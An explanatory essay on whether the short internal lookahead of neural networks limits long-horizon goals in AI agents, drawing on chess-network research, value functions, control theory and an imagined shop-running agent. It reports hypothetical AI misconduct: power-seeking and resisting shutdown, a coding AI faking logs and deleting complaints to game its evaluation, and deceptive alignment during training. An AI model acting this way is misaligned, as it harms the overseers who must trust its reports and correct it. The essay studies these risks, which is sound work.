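# What short internal lookahead implies for long-horizon goals in AI agents

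## What internal lookahead is and why its length might matter

Internal lookahead is a neural network's representation of specific future actions or states, which it uses to choose its present action. Researchers have found it in a strong chess program and some other trained systems, and the lookahead they have found usually reaches only a few steps. Its length might matter to an argument in AI safety about systems that would pursue outcomes months or years away, gathering resources and resisting correction along the way. Whether short lookahead rules out such long-term goals depends on what counts as looking ahead, and on how steps inside the network relate to time in the outside world.

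### From a network to an agent

Suppose a language-model agent has to run a small shop for a year and finish with as much money in the bank as possible. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, let Claude run a shop the size of a small refrigerator in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude's written instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that within a year the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes.

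The shop agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, yields one token. When a customer asks for chocolate milk, the model runs once and produces "We", runs again on the lengthened text and produces "can", and so on to the end of the reply. During each pass, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Internal lookahead, where it exists, is a pattern in these activations.

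Before it replies, the model may also write out its reasoning, such as "The milk sold out in two days last time and a case takes three days to arrive, so order two cases now." This is a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out and then reads back as input. Every later pass can use the written plan. Latent planning is planning that happens only in the model's activations.

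A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and stores its notes. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which one agent, meaning the model and scaffold together, manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Each day opens with a short report on cash, stock and sales. The agent then calls tools to look up records, set prices, order goods or send someone to restock a machine. When it closes the day, the simulator works out what customers bought. The agent can also read and overwrite a notebook. The notebook matters because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and the notes survive when the scaffold condenses the older conversation to make room. Claude needed notes in Anthropic's office for the same reason.

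### Lookahead, search and information about the future

The clearest demonstration of lookahead comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally pairs the network with a separate search program. The researchers removed the search program, so the network had to pick a move in a single forward pass, and gave it puzzles with one winning line of play.

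They then ran two kinds of test. The first used a probe, a small model trained to read some fact off a network's activations. The probe predicted the third half-move of the line, which is the network's own second move, with 92% accuracy (a half-move is one player's turn). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. So the researchers also overwrote the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Overwriting the square where the piece would land on the third half-move sharply reduced the network's confidence in the correct first move. In one middle layer, the average effect was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting most other squares had far less effect. This shows that the network was using a later move to choose the present one, which is why the representation counts as lookahead.

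A network can contain information about the future without doing lookahead. A value function estimates the total future reward expected from a state. The shop agent's network might have learned, in effect, that full shelves and $800 in the bank in March tend to go with a good December. That estimate is about December, but it doesn't represent any particular event between March and then. A cached policy is learned behaviour that serves a distant outcome without the agent working out how to reach it at the moment of acting. For example, the rule "reorder when fewer than six cans are left" helps the year-end balance, but any foresight in it came from training.

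Saying that a system searches is a stronger claim than saying it looks ahead, because search means comparing several possible futures and choosing among them. A shop agent looks ahead if it orders today because it represents the delivery arriving before Friday's rush. To count as searching, it would also have to weigh ordering today against ordering on Wednesday and against dropping the product. In a post about the chess paper, Jenner is careful to claim only lookahead. The experiments covered positions with one clearly best line, and a network might follow a single promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line turned out badly. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since found evidence that the same network considers more than one line.

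Even the weaker claim has an alternative. A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that the network has learned to recognise positions that allow a certain multi-move combination, rather than to step through the moves. The overwriting experiment does not fully rule this out, since a good enough pattern detector might also mark the square where the combination lands. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that even when the network does look ahead, learned priors can override the lookahead, so the network may represent a good continuation but play a different move.

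### Four things that "horizon" can mean

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "horizon", which can mean any of four quantities when applied to an AI system. The shop agent's values below are illustrative guesses.

| Quantity | What it measures | The shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | The number of future steps that one decision takes into account, in whatever unit a study uses (moves, tokens, edges of a graph) | Within one forward pass, perhaps the rest of a phrase; in a written plan, perhaps three weeks of orders |
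| Task length | How long a task takes, usually in skilled-human time | A year on the calendar; about 180 hours of work, if a human shopkeeper would need half an hour a day |
| Reward window | The stretch of consequences for which training rewards or penalises an action | Perhaps an hour, if the developer trained the model on short tasks and graded each at its end |
| Goal scope | How far into the future the outcomes lie that the agent's choices are directed at | Twelve months, if the year-end balance really guides its choices; a few minutes, if pleasing the present customer does |

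Task length gets the most public attention. The research organisation METR publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. This does not measure planning depth. Restocking a fridge 250 times is a long task, but each decision takes only a glance at the shelf, while a chess puzzle may take a minute and require looking several moves ahead. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, measures task length in decisions rather than hours, and adds that it is also independent of how much text a model can take in and whether its memory persists. For example, a scaffold can let a model with a short context window work through a long task by summarising as it goes.

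The reward window can also differ from the goal scope. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the reward window the "incentivized episode", meaning the period after an action over which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from January to July, the window cannot exceed six months, because nothing that happened later could have affected the model. But the goal the model learns may extend beyond the window. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting coins within ten minutes or over all time, and the two goals might earn the same reward throughout training.

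Developers may deliberately give a model goals that extend beyond the period over which it was rewarded in training. Nobody can train a model to run a shop by having it run thousands of shops for a year each and rewarding it at the end of each year. As Carlsmith points out, a developer who wants a model to maximise profit over a year will more plausibly reward actions that look likely to lead to that profit, or take a model trained on other things and put it inside an agent with the goal written into its instructions. The shop agent is an example of the second approach.

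Conversely, a model can complete a long task without having a long-term goal. Suppose the shop's owner asks the model each morning for the next step and approves only good ones, and the model cares only about that morning's approval. The shop may still prosper all year. Carlsmith, who gives a similar case with a billion dollars at stake, suggests that such a system may be better thought of as a succession of short-lived agents than as one persistent agent. He also grants the worry that someone could fairly easily turn it into a dangerous long-term optimizer. So the owner could not infer the agent's goal scope from a year of good shopkeeping alone.

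### Why distant goals cause concern

People worry about a coherent long-horizon optimizer, an agent that consistently works toward one distant outcome over a long period and adapts its methods to circumstances. Such an agent running a shop might sell at a loss in January to win regular customers and switch suppliers in June when prices rise, both to improve the shop's balance in December. Its opposite is an agent with goal drift, which gradually departs from the goal it was given and by June is running the shop mainly to be liked.

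The concern applies even if the agent's goal is not sinister. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who held that capable agents with very different final goals would converge on many of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. This is called instrumental convergence. More cash, a second line of credit and access to the owner's bank account would all raise the expected year-end balance, as would still being switched on in December and preventing the owner from changing the instructions in March. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, attributes the danger to such an agent acting as an adversary, unlike a failed nuclear plant, which does harm but does not try to stop anyone from cleaning up.

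How far ahead an agent's goals extend matters because power takes time to become useful. An agent whose only goal is the current sale gains little from a line of credit. Carlsmith therefore regards systems that plan strategically for long-term objectives as the most dangerous type. They have more time to acquire and use power, and more reason to make a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until someone deploys them. He thinks short-term objectives would probably help, though a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

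Formal work also suggests this. It usually models patience with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step of delay, so a reward r arriving after t steps counts for γ^t × r. With daily steps and γ = 0.999, a dollar at the end of the shop's year is worth about 69 cents on the first day. With γ = 0.9, it is worth almost nothing. Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. They also conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a related result by Elliott Thornley that patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to interfere with its own off switch.

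None of this is settled. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that an agent may have a rich set of final goals, in which case self-preservation has to serve the whole set. For example, a shop agent that also aims to do as its owner asks might do worse overall by avoiding shutdown. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose criticism Clark discusses, finds that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards some of these behaviours, and that an agent with such desires is no more likely than not to make choices that favour survival.

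Carlsmith's argument requires "agentic planning", meaning that the system makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Most importantly for the question of lookahead, he sets no condition on the algorithm. The system only has to come close enough to agentic planning for that description to predict its behaviour. His borderline case is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out flexible strategies over long games, and he leaves open whether it represents the long-term consequences of its actions or merely behaves in ways that training found to work. The concern plainly requires long goal scope and some skill at adapting means to ends, but it is much less clear whether it also requires planning depth.

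### The puzzle

Measured lookahead within a single forward pass is short, at most seven half-moves in Cruz's study of the chess network. Yet agents finish work that takes people hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates for October 2026, in which its agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours without human intervention. Lookahead and task length are measured in different units, but the gap between them is very large however they are converted. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, over many millions of tokens. In a run of ten million tokens, a forward pass that looked ten tokens ahead would cover a millionth of the run.

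People draw four different conclusions from short lookahead. Some think it weakens the concern about long-horizon goals, because a system that cannot represent distant consequences when it acts is less likely to steer consistently towards them. Others reply that lookahead depth does not limit how distant a goal can be, since a value function or a cached policy can guide actions towards a distant outcome with no lookahead at all. A third group argues that chain of thought, memory and scaffolds can link short plans from separate forward passes into long pursuits. A fourth group thinks short lookahead mainly forces systems to write long plans down, where people have some chance of reading them.

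## The case that short lookahead weakens the concern

Few authors make the full argument that short lookahead weakens the concern about long-horizon goals. Its parts come from comments on the chess results, a post about how networks compute, and an essay about which jobs AI will do well. Some of these writers would probably reject the argument as a whole.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the argument looks like this:

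1. To keep steering towards a distant outcome in circumstances unlike its training, an agent must work out the distant consequences of its actions.
2. When neural networks choose an action, they work out consequences only a few steps ahead.
3. Any long-range purpose in their behaviour therefore comes from patterns they learned in training.
4. Learned patterns work on familiar ground and fail outside it.
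5. So AI systems that run on such networks are unlikely to pursue a distant outcome coherently once circumstances become unfamiliar.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to reach the conclusion. The two steps about learned patterns answer the objection that AI agents already seem to pursue long-range aims. The shop agent orders milk in time and may well finish the year in profit. According to this argument, it succeeds because its training text included a lot about shopkeeping, and it would run the shop badly if the city closed the street for six months.

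Unfamiliar ground matters because the worrying behaviour would happen there. An agent that tried to stop its owner from changing its instructions, or to get hold of the owner's bank account unnoticed, would be attempting something it had never practised, against people who would respond. (It may have read plenty of fiction on the subject, which makes the ground a little less unfamiliar than it sounds.)

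Support for premise 1 is mostly indirect. Van der Merwe and Stafforini, in *FTX collapse, value lock-in, and counterarguments to AI x-risk*, report that Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, counts "limited AI" among his hopes for safety, meaning systems that do not do long-term general planning. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner recalls that people who study existential risk talk a lot about models being scary if they can search or plan internally. Both remarks treat planning as a source of danger, but premise 1 is the stronger claim that the danger largely goes away without such planning.

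The commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues who suspected Leela of recognising multi-move patterns describes a knight sacrifice that often leads to checkmate when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can swing across to attack it. A network can learn this pattern and exceptions to it, such as positions where a bishop can drop back and block the rook's check. But if no training game contained that block, the network would sacrifice the knight for nothing, whereas a player who stepped through the moves would notice the bishop. The commenter adds that nearly every deep combination is new, because the number of possible positions grows so fast with depth. This supports premise 1 and premise 4, that patterns fail in unfamiliar situations.

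Jenner answered that patterns vary in how general they are. A network trained on examples of a bishop blocking a rook's checkmate on one square might recognise the block only there, or anywhere on that file, or against any rook, or even when the rook is trapping a queen instead of a king. He saw no clear point at which pattern recognition becomes lookahead, and guessed that Leela is somewhere in between. If he is right, premise 4 is only partly true, and how far it holds may change as networks improve.

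The main evidence for premise 2 is the short lookahead measured in Leela. Another commenter pointed to a 2024 paper by Ruoss and colleagues on chess without search, in which networks seemed to gain little beyond about eight layers. The commenter took this as a sign that ordinary training struggles to produce deeper lookahead, but thought an architecture whose layers reuse the same weights might do better. So even on this reading, the short lookahead could be specific to present designs.

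### The bag of heuristics

The learned patterns in premise 3 might be what *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post, calls heuristics. These are simple, local functions that a network learns from its training data, such as lookups, sums or yes-or-no tests. One heuristic might raise the network's "dog" signal when it detects dog ears and a snout. Another might look up the location of the Eiffel Tower and return Paris. On this view, each layer holds many heuristics, and later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. A full account of one forward pass might, by the post's rough guess, list between a thousand and a million heuristics.

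The "all there is" half of the hypothesis is that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what neural networks compute. The "all you need" half is that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach and surpass human-level AI. The author is less sure of the second half.

Some evidence favours the first. Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, seems to predict legal moves with a collection of local rules. The post also quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote about four years earlier that systems trained by trial and error look like "a grab bag of heuristics". Shah expected the heuristics to become more general as systems grew more powerful, but not to separate neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search procedure. All this evidence is biased, as the post acknowledges, because researchers can find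 simple rules far more easily than complicated structures.

All of this supports premise 3, that apparent purpose is learned pattern, but it does little for premise 4 and may even weaken it. According to the hypothesis, networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways their training data never showed. The post cites experiments on small artificial tasks in which transformers (the architecture behind most language models) did this. The shop agent may never have read about a street closing for six months, but it may still have useful habits for dealing with falling sales, leases, deliveries and angry customers, and these could combine into a sensible response.

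A deeper difficulty is that, as the post's author accepts, heuristics might themselves carry out search or planning, just as simple instructions carry out a complicated computer program. With enough heuristics a network can approximate any function, so any high-level behaviour could emerge, including the kind people worry about. The author admits that if the bag of heuristics can be any size, the hypothesis fits every prediction about future systems, and says the testable part is the claim that humans will be able to understand the heuristics they find.

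The hypothesis therefore supports the five-step argument only if we also assume that heuristics combine too poorly to keep an agent on course in new conditions. That may be true of some systems, but it doesn't follow from their being made of heuristics.

### Short-term and long-term systems

Another argument for a similar conclusion starts from training and usefulness and doesn't address the depth of lookahead. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass humans in many fields, but they doubt that an AI with long-term goals would then take control.

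The essay defines goals in retrospect. An agent has a goal if trying to achieve it is the simplest explanation for everything the agent did. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and picking stocks for next week's return all count as short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside a network, so a system with no lookahead could have a ten-year goal. The essay therefore cannot support the inference from short lookahead to short-term goals.

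They argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to hold. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They think the second is necessary because people facing a hostile AI with long-term goals would have help from powerful AIs with short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. If the all-AI firm has no great advantage, the second hypothesis fails.

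Barak and Edelman expect no great advantage partly because returns to planning diminish as the horizon lengthens. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin a few days ahead, but the margin shrinks until the best forecast is little better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where small disturbances grow and many people react to one another, so that beyond some point more intelligence would not improve prediction.

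One argument against the concern relies on Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors scored about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, the argument goes, executives would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. This is weak evidence because, as one commenter replied, boards select executives imperfectly, and for experience and many other abilities, so the average score would fall short of that level even if intelligence helped a great deal.

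The weather comparison is better but also has a gap. Vanessa Kosoy objected in the comments that weather varies within fixed bounds, whereas resources and technology can keep growing. An agent can know that more money and better tools will probably help without predicting the state of the world in 2040. One of the essay's authors replied that such trends are the predictable part of the future, which simple rules already capture. That reply may protect the claim about competitive advantage, but it weakens premise 1. If simple rules capture all that anyone can know about the far future, an agent can pursue a distant outcome by following them, as human executives presumably do, without working out distant consequences.

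The essay's other main claim is that reinforcement learning provides little useful feedback on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a system act and adjusts it according to the reward it earns. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the end is (1 − p)^H. With p at 1%, a system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. The system learns nothing from nearly all the long attempts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, avoided this problem because chess allows few moves at each turn and, unlike running a company for a decade, lets a program return to an earlier position and try again.

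Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, even if they later use them for long jobs. They also don't expect experience on the job to change much. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens a year, while Barak and Edelman expect training to use around a trillion, which would take that worker half a million years to read (they write five million years, apparently a slip).

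One argument for expecting training on short tasks to produce short-term goals is that a long-term goal will arise *reliably* only if it correlates with the training objective. For example, if OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 tried to maximise its total prediction score over everything it wrote, it would print "blah" forever, because the repetition becomes very easy to predict after the first ten or so and the later scores would make up for the few bad ones at the start. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that humans had written. This shows that a model need not extend its training objective over time, but not that a model trained on longer tasks, with rewards for the consequences of its own actions, would be equally indifferent to later scores.

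### How long-term goals might arise anyway

The most detailed reply came from a commenter who agreed with much of the essay, including the expectation that AI will have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. He objected that Barak and Edelman had considered only one way for long-term goals to become common, in which developers deliberately train long-range planners, and he described two others.

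The first begins with an AI that writes code. Its developer could judge the code by reading it and asking for explanations, or could run it and see what users report in the first hour. Running it usually tells the developer more, so competition favours that method. But this rewards the AI for anything that makes the first hour look good, including faking logs and deleting complaints. Weeks later, the developer discovers some of the tampering, labels it as bad and trains on it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that someone would catch later, in which case its choices now depend on events weeks away. Each round of corrections lengthens the reward window, even though the developer only wanted good code. The commenter put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at 40%, which he called a wild guess.

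In the comment thread on Barak and Edelman's essay, another participant objected that firms would notice tampering because it hurts their business, and that even a very capable system would find it hard to hide tampering every time. One of the essayists also suggested dividing the work, so that one AI writes code and another is rewarded for finding faults in it. The commenter accepted that developers would probably do this, but replied that the AIs might all do better on their separate measures by undermining human checks. The disagreement depends on whether firms bear the consequences of their own mistakes or pass them on to society, and the thread did not settle it.

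The second route is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a goal its developers did not intend. Suppose a model acquires a long-term goal partway through training. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to score well, because a poor score would lead training to change the goal. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason, whereas the only short-term goals that produce equally good scores are those close to "score well on this task". Training that selects only for high scores might therefore produce a model with a long-term goal. A respondent called this story speculative but plausible, and doubted that anyone can yet predict which kinds of goal training tends to favour.

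Short lookahead matters more for some of these routes than for others. Deceptive alignment seems to require a model to connect its current behaviour with its goals after deployment, and a defender of premise 2 can say that a network that works out only a few steps ahead will not make that connection. But the connection is a single inference, which a model could read in its training text or write down for itself. The tampering story requires even less inference, because a model could learn a habit of avoiding whatever people later discover without representing the discovery.

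The paper's defenders argued that a system with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) needs something like 100 billion adjustments, so developers have to train it on an objective they can score quickly. They suggested that this approach was "almost in direct contradiction to long-term goals". The commenter called it a headwind, which makes AI worse at complex skills that only long trials can test but does not prevent a system from pursuing a long-range goal by simple means. In his view, most planning is short-range thinking applied to long-range questions. Language models learn by predicting the next token and still understand a fair amount about how events unfold over years, so he thought a little further training might turn that understanding towards distant goals.

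Somebody then asked whether this meant that AI in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly alone for long periods. The reply was that it did not. A self-driving car would one day drive from New York to Los Angeles, but it would do so by completing many short stretches, each of which a human could understand, and not because training had rewarded it only on arrival. That forecast has held up reasonably well, since OpenAI now reports that agents finish some four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. It is also a much weaker claim than the conclusion of the five-step argument. The questioner expected such systems to be hard to interpret and to have at least some long-term goals, even if most of their goals were short-term, and the car example does not rule this out.

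### Search with a swappable objective

Jenner draws few safety conclusions from the lookahead he and his colleagues studied in Leela. In his reflections on that work, he writes that the usual safety reasons for studying learned search apply to a particular kind, in which the network holds a compact representation of its objective and a general search procedure consults it. A satellite navigation system works this way, using the same procedure to find a route to whatever destination is entered. A network like this would worry people because it would use all its competence to pursue whatever objective it held, including one that training had put there by accident. But researchers might also be able to find the objective and change it.

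Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to have anything of the sort, though his team did not explicitly look for it. Any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and the network could search without representing the goal of winning.

Even a network that demonstrably looks ahead may lack the general, redirectable search in the classic worry, so finding lookahead falls well short of showing that a network is a dangerous optimizer. Leela mildly confirms the view of those who already doubt that networks plan in any deep sense.

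But the same observation also weakens the argument. Leela wins games at a very high level, probably without an explicit objective and with lookahead of only a few moves. Jenner notes that much of its strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, where the lookahead mechanisms appear to be far less common. (The experiments used only 2.5% of an already selected set of puzzles.) Leela therefore reaches the outcome it was trained to reach in a long game mostly through good judgement one move at a time. A defender of premise 4 can accept all this, because chess is familiar to Leela from training. But it counts against the view that steady progress towards a distant result must come from explicit planning.

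A reader suggested that forecasting a model's future actions could reveal a planned coup even if the model doesn't represent its objective explicitly. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives may matter less for safety than he had implied, but he doubted that current methods could make such forecasts. He said they could not even establish whether Leela is "trying" to win or pursuing something that tends to accompany winning. He also told Filan that planning in a language model might look different from the unusually clean lookahead in chess, which is a reason for caution about both reassuring and alarming conclusions.

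### Where the other views break the argument

Some people think lookahead depth does not limit how distant an agent's goals can be, because a value function can substitute for planning the route. They therefore reject premise 1. Many of them also doubt premise 4 and think learned judgement can carry over to new circumstances.

People who point to chain of thought, memory and scaffolds can accept premise 1, but they reject premise 2 as a claim about whole agents, even if it holds for a single forward pass.

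On the view that short lookahead forces plans into writing, both premises still hold for a single pass, but the inference in step 3 fails because long-range purpose can come from a plan that the system wrote down and later read, as well as from learned patterns. An agent could therefore pursue a distant outcome in unfamiliar situations, but it would have difficulty doing so without leaving a written trace.

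## The case that lookahead depth does not limit how far a goal reaches

Reinforcement learning gives a well-known reason to doubt the first premise of the five-step argument, that an agent must work out the distant consequences of its actions to keep steering towards a distant outcome. An agent with a good estimate of how promising each situation is can take account of the whole future while looking only one step ahead.

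### How one step can be enough

The exact value function, usually written V*, gives the total discounted reward that an agent would earn from a state s if it acted as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × V*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor. If chance or other people affect what follows, an average of V* over the possible next states replaces V*(s′). The most an agent can get from state s is the immediate reward for its best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to.

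Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest total in the brackets. It looks one step ahead and uses a single number, V*(s′), for everything after that. By the equation, its first reward plus γ × V*(s′) equals V*(s), and the same relation holds at every later state. After n steps, the discounted rewards it has collected plus γ^n × V* of its current state therefore still add up to V*(s). As n grows, γ^n shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the discounted rewards alone add up to V*(s), which is the most any agent could collect from s, however far ahead it looked.

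*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent behaves optimally whether it plans one step ahead or fifty, provided that it adds the exact value function to the end of its plan and uses the same discount factor for both the plan and the value function.

An agent stands in a corridor, 20 steps from a prize worth 1. A side exit at the start gives a reward of 0.3 at once and ends the game. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the prize is worth 0.95^20, or about 0.36, from the start, so the agent should walk on. An agent that looks three steps ahead without a value function finds only empty corridor, so it counts walking as worth nothing and takes the exit. An agent that looks one step ahead with an accurate value function compares the exit's 0.3 with the discounted value of the next square.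 That square is worth 0.95^19, which discounts to about 0.36, so the agent walks on and eventually collects the prize without ever representing the route.

Training doesn't need long lookahead to build up these values either, because each update compares only neighbouring squares. Once the agent has found the prize, training can give the square beside it a value of 0.95, the square before that 0.95 × 0.95, and so on back to the entrance.

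With these payoffs, the agent will turn down the exit for a prize up to 23 steps away. If γ is 0.99, the prize can be up to 119 steps away, and if γ is 0.999, about 1,200. The agent looks one step ahead in every case, so its patience, measured by γ, limits how distant a goal it will pursue.

### What errors cost

Nobody has an exact value function for anything as complicated as running a shop. Suppose the agent's estimate is wrong by at most e in any state. The agent looks h steps ahead, correctly predicts what its actions will lead to, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. The error enters only at the end of the plan, where discounting shrinks it to γ^h × e. At worst, the agent overrates a poor action by that much and underrates the best one by the same amount, so one decision can cost it at most 2 × γ^h × e. Adding up this cost over all future decisions, with discounting,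 amounts to dividing by 1 − γ:

loss ≤ 2 × γ^h × e / (1 − γ)

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives the one-step version of this bound. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, an agent that looks one step ahead can lose at most 198e, where e is the error in its value function. Looking five more steps ahead lowers that to 188e, while reducing the error to a tenth lowers it to 19.8e. With a higher γ, the five extra steps lower the bound by a smaller percentage, but the smaller error still lowers it by 90%.

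| Discount factor γ | How much five extra steps lower the bound | Extra steps that match a tenfold cut in e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | about 22 |
| 0.95 | 23% | about 45 |
| 0.99 | 5% | about 229 |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | about 2,300 |

Concerns about long-horizon goals mostly involve patient agents. This bound implies that a few more or fewer steps of lookahead make very little difference for such agents.

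This bound deserves limited weight, partly because it describes the worst case, which may be far from what happens. In the corridor, the agent could underrate the next square by 0.06 and still walk on, losing nothing, although the bound for an error of that size allows a loss of more than twice the prize. The bound also changes if the agent carries out all h steps of a plan before planning again. Because the agent then chooses only once every h steps, 1 − γ^h replaces 1 − γ in the denominator. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound of this form. With γ at 0.99, planning six steps ahead instead of one then lowers the bound from 198e to about 32e, not far short of the improvement from a tenfold better value function. The theorem also includes a term for errors in the agent's model of the world, which accumulate over the simulated steps, so long plans help only an agent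 that can predict what its actions will do.

In game-playing programs, lookahead seems to matter more than the first bound implies. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaZero plays much better with search than with its heavily trained network alone, because the search corrects for the network's imperfections. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also improves a great deal when it simulates long stretches of play before choosing a move. The paper's explanation is that one step of lookahead amounts to a step of Newton's method, which solves equations very quickly when it starts from a decent guess. The value function provides that guess. The paper even calls training secondary to this step.

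That is a strong point about skill, but it does not show that search gives AlphaZero its goal. Search makes AlphaZero better at winning, but even without search it plays towards a win at the end of the game, which may be a hundred moves away.

### Controllers that plan three steps ahead

Engineers have long combined short plans with estimates of the distant future. In model predictive control, a controller measures the current state and uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps. It carries out only the first action, then measures and plans again. To account for what comes after the last step, it adds a terminal cost, a number for how good or bad the plan's final state is. *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes this number as a substitute for predictions beyond the last step, much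 like the value function in reinforcement learning.

Hamze and colleagues designed a truck that chooses an acceleration and decides whether to change lanes at each step. It plans three steps ahead, assuming that nearby vehicles will stay in their lanes and keep their current acceleration. A network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning estimates the cost of everything after those three steps, called the terminal cost. Changing lanes may have a disadvantage now and a benefit well after the third step, and the truck accounts for that benefit through the terminal cost.

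Hamze and colleagues tested the truck in simulated traffic whose drivers reacted to it. The planner with the learned terminal cost had no collisions and the lowest overall cost of any configuration they tried, including the same kind of planner without a terminal cost and the learned driving policy without a planner. So a three-step planner can drive well and account for long-run costs when it has a learned estimate of them, but that estimate did not make planning redundant.

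The quality of the estimate matters a lot when the plan is short. *Stable MPC with maximal terminal sets and quadratic terminal costs* (2024) shows that a controller with a short horizon and a poor terminal cost, which is its estimate of the costs beyond that horizon, can be stable and still behave quite differently from one that is optimal over the infinite future. The difference shrinks as the horizon lengthens.

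### A step can be a move or a month

Planning depth is the number of steps an agent plans ahead, but each step can take almost any length of time. The shop agent might plan to put a vending machine in the station, run it for three months, and spend the profits on a lease for a second shop. That plan has three steps and could take most of a year.

Temporal abstraction means treating a long course of action as a single unit. The planner needs to know only roughly how long it takes, what reward it brings and what situation it leaves behind. In the Bellman equation, the whole project replaces a single action, and if it lasts k days, γ^k replaces γ. With the shop's daily discount factor of 0.999, a month-long project multiplies the value of what follows by about 0.97, so even a plan of three such steps loses little to discounting.

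Studies of people also use steps of different sizes. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path across a grid on their phones, collecting gems without visiting any point twice. Heading for the nearest gem each time worked in some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where people had to think up to eight gems ahead. The researchers measured depth in gems, though reaching one could take several moves, and they say that planning depth has no unique definition.

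The short lookahead in Leela is harder to interpret as a limit on AI systems in general because a step in chess is always one half-move, while a step in a language model's plan can cover much more time. A model that represented "open the second shop" as its next step would be looking months ahead in a single step. An experiment that searched only for the next few tokens might miss that plan.

But someone still has to carry out the month-long step, and the estimate of its outcome may be wrong. An agent that has learned to group hours into days and days into weeks might also group weeks into months, and so plan over much longer periods than any it met in training. This is plausible, but it assumes that the agent can predict the results of a month's work about as well as those of a day's work.

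### People plan a few moves ahead too

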